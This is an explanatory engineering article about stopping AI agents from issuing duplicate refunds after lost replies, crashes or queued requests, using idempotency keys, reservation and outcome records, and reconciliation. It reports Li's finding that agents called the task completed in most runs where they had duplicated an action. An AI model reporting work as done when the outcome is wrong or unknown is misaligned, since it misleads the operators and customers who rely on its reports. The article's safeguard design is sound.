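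Checking whether the refund exists before sending it again doesn't prevent a duplicate if the first request is still in progress. Li (2026) proves this in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* by comparing two cases. In one, the first request is lost, so the agent must eventually send another to finish the job. In the other, the first request sits in a queue for longer than the agent waits. Every check gives the same result in both cases, so the agent also sends another request when the first is only queued, and the queued request and the new one both take effect. Checking alone is safe only if the agent knows the longest time a request can remain in progress.

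Li tested nine recent models in 25,930 simulated runs. When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5 percent of runs, because they checked first. When the request was still in progress, they repeated the action in 56 percent. In 90 percent of the main experiment's runs where an action was duplicated, the agent reported the task as completed. The shop should therefore base its message to the customer on the payment service's records, not on the agent's report.

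Idempotency keys helped more than waiting longer. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, agents that waited up to an hour before checking got the right result in 84 percent of runs and took about 50 minutes on average. When every tool accepted an idempotency key, agents got the right result in 92 percent of runs, in about a minute. Li simulated all the services, and the success rate for waiting depends on the delays Li chose.

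### What an idempotency key does

The payment company Stripe lets a client attach a key to each request that creates or changes something. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the main version of its interface saves the first result for a key and returns it for every retry. If a retry has the same key but a different amount, Stripe returns an error.

The key has to stay the same across attempts. In Li's tests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. Two other retries used a new key that the agent had made up, and both caused duplicates. The gateway should therefore create the key, save it before sending anything, and ignore any key that the model supplies.

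Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, propose computing the key from the call:

key = hash(agent, type of action, arguments, time period)

This needs no stored key. However, a retry in the next time period would get a new key, and two separate 100-dollar refunds in the same period could get the same key. The shop can avoid both problems by deriving the key from its own identifier for the operation, `refund-7731-1`.

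Keys also expire. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* says that Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours and that reusing a key after its removal can start a new request. If the connection drops on Friday evening and the gateway restarts on Sunday, a retry with the old key could pay the customer twice. Stripe tells clients to stop retrying after 24 hours and find out what happened.

Even a retry with a valid idempotency key may not show whether a refund was executed. If the first attempt ended in a status 500 server error, Stripe returns the same error to every retry with that key, although the refund may have gone through.

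The shop can use a key only if the tool accepts one. In the Model Context Protocol, a server can use `idempotentHint` to mark a tool as safe to repeat, but this mark does not supply a key. Trofimov and Novikov examined the descriptions of 98,291 MCP tools and concluded that the standard marks cannot fully express what a client needs to recover safely. A tool may accept a key as an argument, but each tool does this in its own way. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) proposes a common format for ordinary web requests, but it was still an IETF draft in October.

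### From the reservation to the outcome record

The gateway needs its own records to know which refunds to investigate after a crash. The refund could go through these steps.

1. The decision point allows the refund and saves the decision record.
2. The gateway saves a reservation with the operation's identifier, the exact arguments and the idempotency key. No other program can now start the same operation.
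3. The gateway marks the refund as in flight and waits until this is durable.
4. It sends the refund with the key, and includes `refund-7731-1` in the details that the payment service stores.
5. The payment service moves the money and replies.
6. The gateway saves an outcome record and marks the operation as complete.

After the dropped connection, the outcome record might contain:

```json
{
  "operation_id": "refund-7731-1",
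  "decision": "allow",
  "outcome": "unknown",
  "payment_reference": null,
  "last_checked": "2026-12-05T12:01:30Z"
}
```

The reservation works only if claiming it is a single operation. In *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026), programs made 6,560 attempts to claim 82 single-use permissions, with 32 or 128 programs competing for each. Exactly one program obtained each permission.

If the gateway crashes, its last saved state determines what it does next.

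| Last saved state | What the gateway knows | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | It has not sent the refund | Start again from the decision |
| Reserved | It had not sent the refund when it saved this state | Make sure the old process has stopped, then decide again |
| In flight | The refund may have gone out | Ask the payment service |
| Complete | The refund went out | Return the saved result |

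The old process matters in the second row because it may only have stalled and could still send the refund. If an action may have been sent, *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, never treats a timeout or a crash as evidence that it wasn't.

Reconciliation means checking with the payment service and updating the shop's records to match. The gateway looks for a refund with the identifier `refund-7731-1`. If it finds one, it saves the payment reference and the outcome. If it finds none, the request may still be in progress, so the gateway can retry with the same key while the key is valid. Once the key has expired, a person has to investigate.

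Before retrying, the gateway should also run the policy again, because the shop may have lowered its limit since the first attempt. If the policy now denies the refund, the gateway should not retry, but it still has to watch for the original refund. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, point out that a client cannot promise to cancel a request the provider has accepted unless the provider offers a way to do so.

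Fixed code can make most of these choices. Zhu and colleagues compared a planner that searched several steps ahead with three simpler methods in 37 simulated cases. Each of the four confirmed that 28 tasks were complete. All four had a list of every possible outcome, which a real shop would not have.

### Ten kinds of fault

Xu tested how much these parts contribute by building a runtime with all of them and then removing some. The trials replayed 96 saved model responses from 24 invented cases, so differences between models could not affect the results. The tools added an alert, updated a ticket, or changed a case's status. A separate recorder at the target counted what actually happened.

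| When the fault occurs | Faults |
|---|---|
| Before the action takes effect | Invalid permission; crash after the reservation; crash while in flight |
| After the action takes effect | Lost or late reply; crash before the completion record; failed write of the evidence; failed write of the completion record |
| At various points | Pause or stop; repeated request; tampering with the evidence |

Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. The following counts were the same on both.

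In 200 trials with either a crash after the action took effect or a repeated request, the full runtime never repeated an action. Three simpler versions, which had no reservation and no protection against repeats, each repeated an action in 117 of the trials. A later test of lost and late replies helps explain why they did not repeat every action. In that test, they repeated all 66 alerts and ticket updates but none of the 34 status changes, because the target system refused to move a case out of a status it had already left. A payment service that rejects a second full refund gives the same kind of protection.

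Xu then removed only reconciliation. The runtime still never repeated an action, but in all 100 trials where it crashed after the effect, it could not determine whether the action had happened. The shop would avoid a double payment but could not give the customer an answer. When Xu instead removed the reservation and completion records, all 170 actions in the relevant trials took effect without a final record. That change removed four features at once, so the result does not show which matters most.

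The full runtime ran at roughly one-seventh the speed of the version that failed open. It handled 3 operations a second on Windows, compared with 20.6, and 42 on Linux, compared with 319. Xu did not measure how much each part contributed to the slowdown, and the Windows test wrote to an external USB drive, so an organization's own figures could be very different. Rejecting invalid permissions did not require the full runtime. A simple version that kept nothing on disk blocked all 100 unauthorized actions and was no slower than the one that failed open.

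The runtime also did not mark an action as complete without saved evidence. When Xu made the evidence writes fail, 75 of 100 trials on each platform ended unresolved. The runtime saves this evidence only after the target has acted, so withholding the completion mark does not prevent the action.

Xu wrote both the runtime and the target, and each trial ran on a single machine. The run on the second platform replayed the same inputs, so it shows that the software behaved consistently but is not an independent replication.

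### How Janus holds a payment back

The outbox in Janus, the system that Arslan tested on loans, works as follows for a tool connected through MCP.

1. A proxy in front of the tool server intercepts the call.
2. Janus checks the call and saves the decision. If the answer is a refusal, the tool server never receives the call.
3. If Janus allows the call, it goes into the outbox.
4. When the job reaches the point where the action may go out, the outbox saves a record that it is releasing the call.
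5. Only when that record is durable does the proxy send the call to the tool server.

This order prevents a payment without a decision record, but not a double payment. If a crash interrupts the release, Janus may send the call again after restarting. Its outbox stores an idempotency key, but the proxy does not pass the key on, so the tool server cannot use it to recognise the repeat.

With Janus's Python library, the client program makes the payment, so a refusal blocks the payment only if the client obeys it. If a client ignored a refusal, the Janus log would show the refusal, and only the payment service's records would show the payment. All of Arslan's results with a real model, including the lending test, used this library. They show that the client obeyed the refusals, but they don't show whether Janus could have stopped a client that ignored them.

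Arslan tested recovery by killing Janus's job coordinator at every step of 14 scenarios, such as a refused payment or an action waiting in the outbox. Thirteen scenarios ran inside a single program, with 144 kills, and thirteen, mostly the same ones, ran through Janus's background service, with 81 kills. After every kill, the job resumed and reached the same outcome as an uninterrupted run. In a separate 72-hour test, Arslan killed the program that writes the log 81,033 times and found no damage to the log.

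These results are good evidence that Janus can continue a job after its own process dies. They do not cover a power failure, and reaching the same outcome does not rule out a second call to the tool. The shop can test for a second call with a mock payment service. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends killing the program after the outside action succeeds but before the program saves the completion record. On restart, the program should return the saved result, reach the same final state, or stop and report that the outcome is unknown, without issuing a second refund.

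### When the last record fails

Suppose the payment service confirms the refund, but the gateway's disk fails before the outcome record is saved. The money has already moved, so returning "deny" would mislead the customer and the agent. The agent might then offer store credit to a customer who has already received the refund. If the gateway had instead failed to save the decision record, it could have held the refund.

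The gateway should report that the refund went out but its record is incomplete, and alert whoever runs the log. The reservation should stay in place, and the 450 dollars should still count toward the customer's daily budget. When the disk works again, the gateway can find the refund by its identifier and save the missing record. That record should show when the gateway wrote it and that the information came from the payment service afterwards. If the gateway crashed before reporting anything, it can use the in-flight record to determine which refund to look for.

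If the refund turns out to be wrong, the shop can ask for the money back or, where it has the right, charge the customer again. He and Yu treat any such correction as a new action that needs its own authorization. The correction also needs its own decision and outcome records, because it too can fail halfway. The original refund stays in the log, since the customer did receive the money.

Some actions cannot be reversed. If the agent emails a customer's address to a stranger, deleting the shop's copy of the message does not retrieve the address. The shop can use the mail service's records to find out who received the message and warn the customer.
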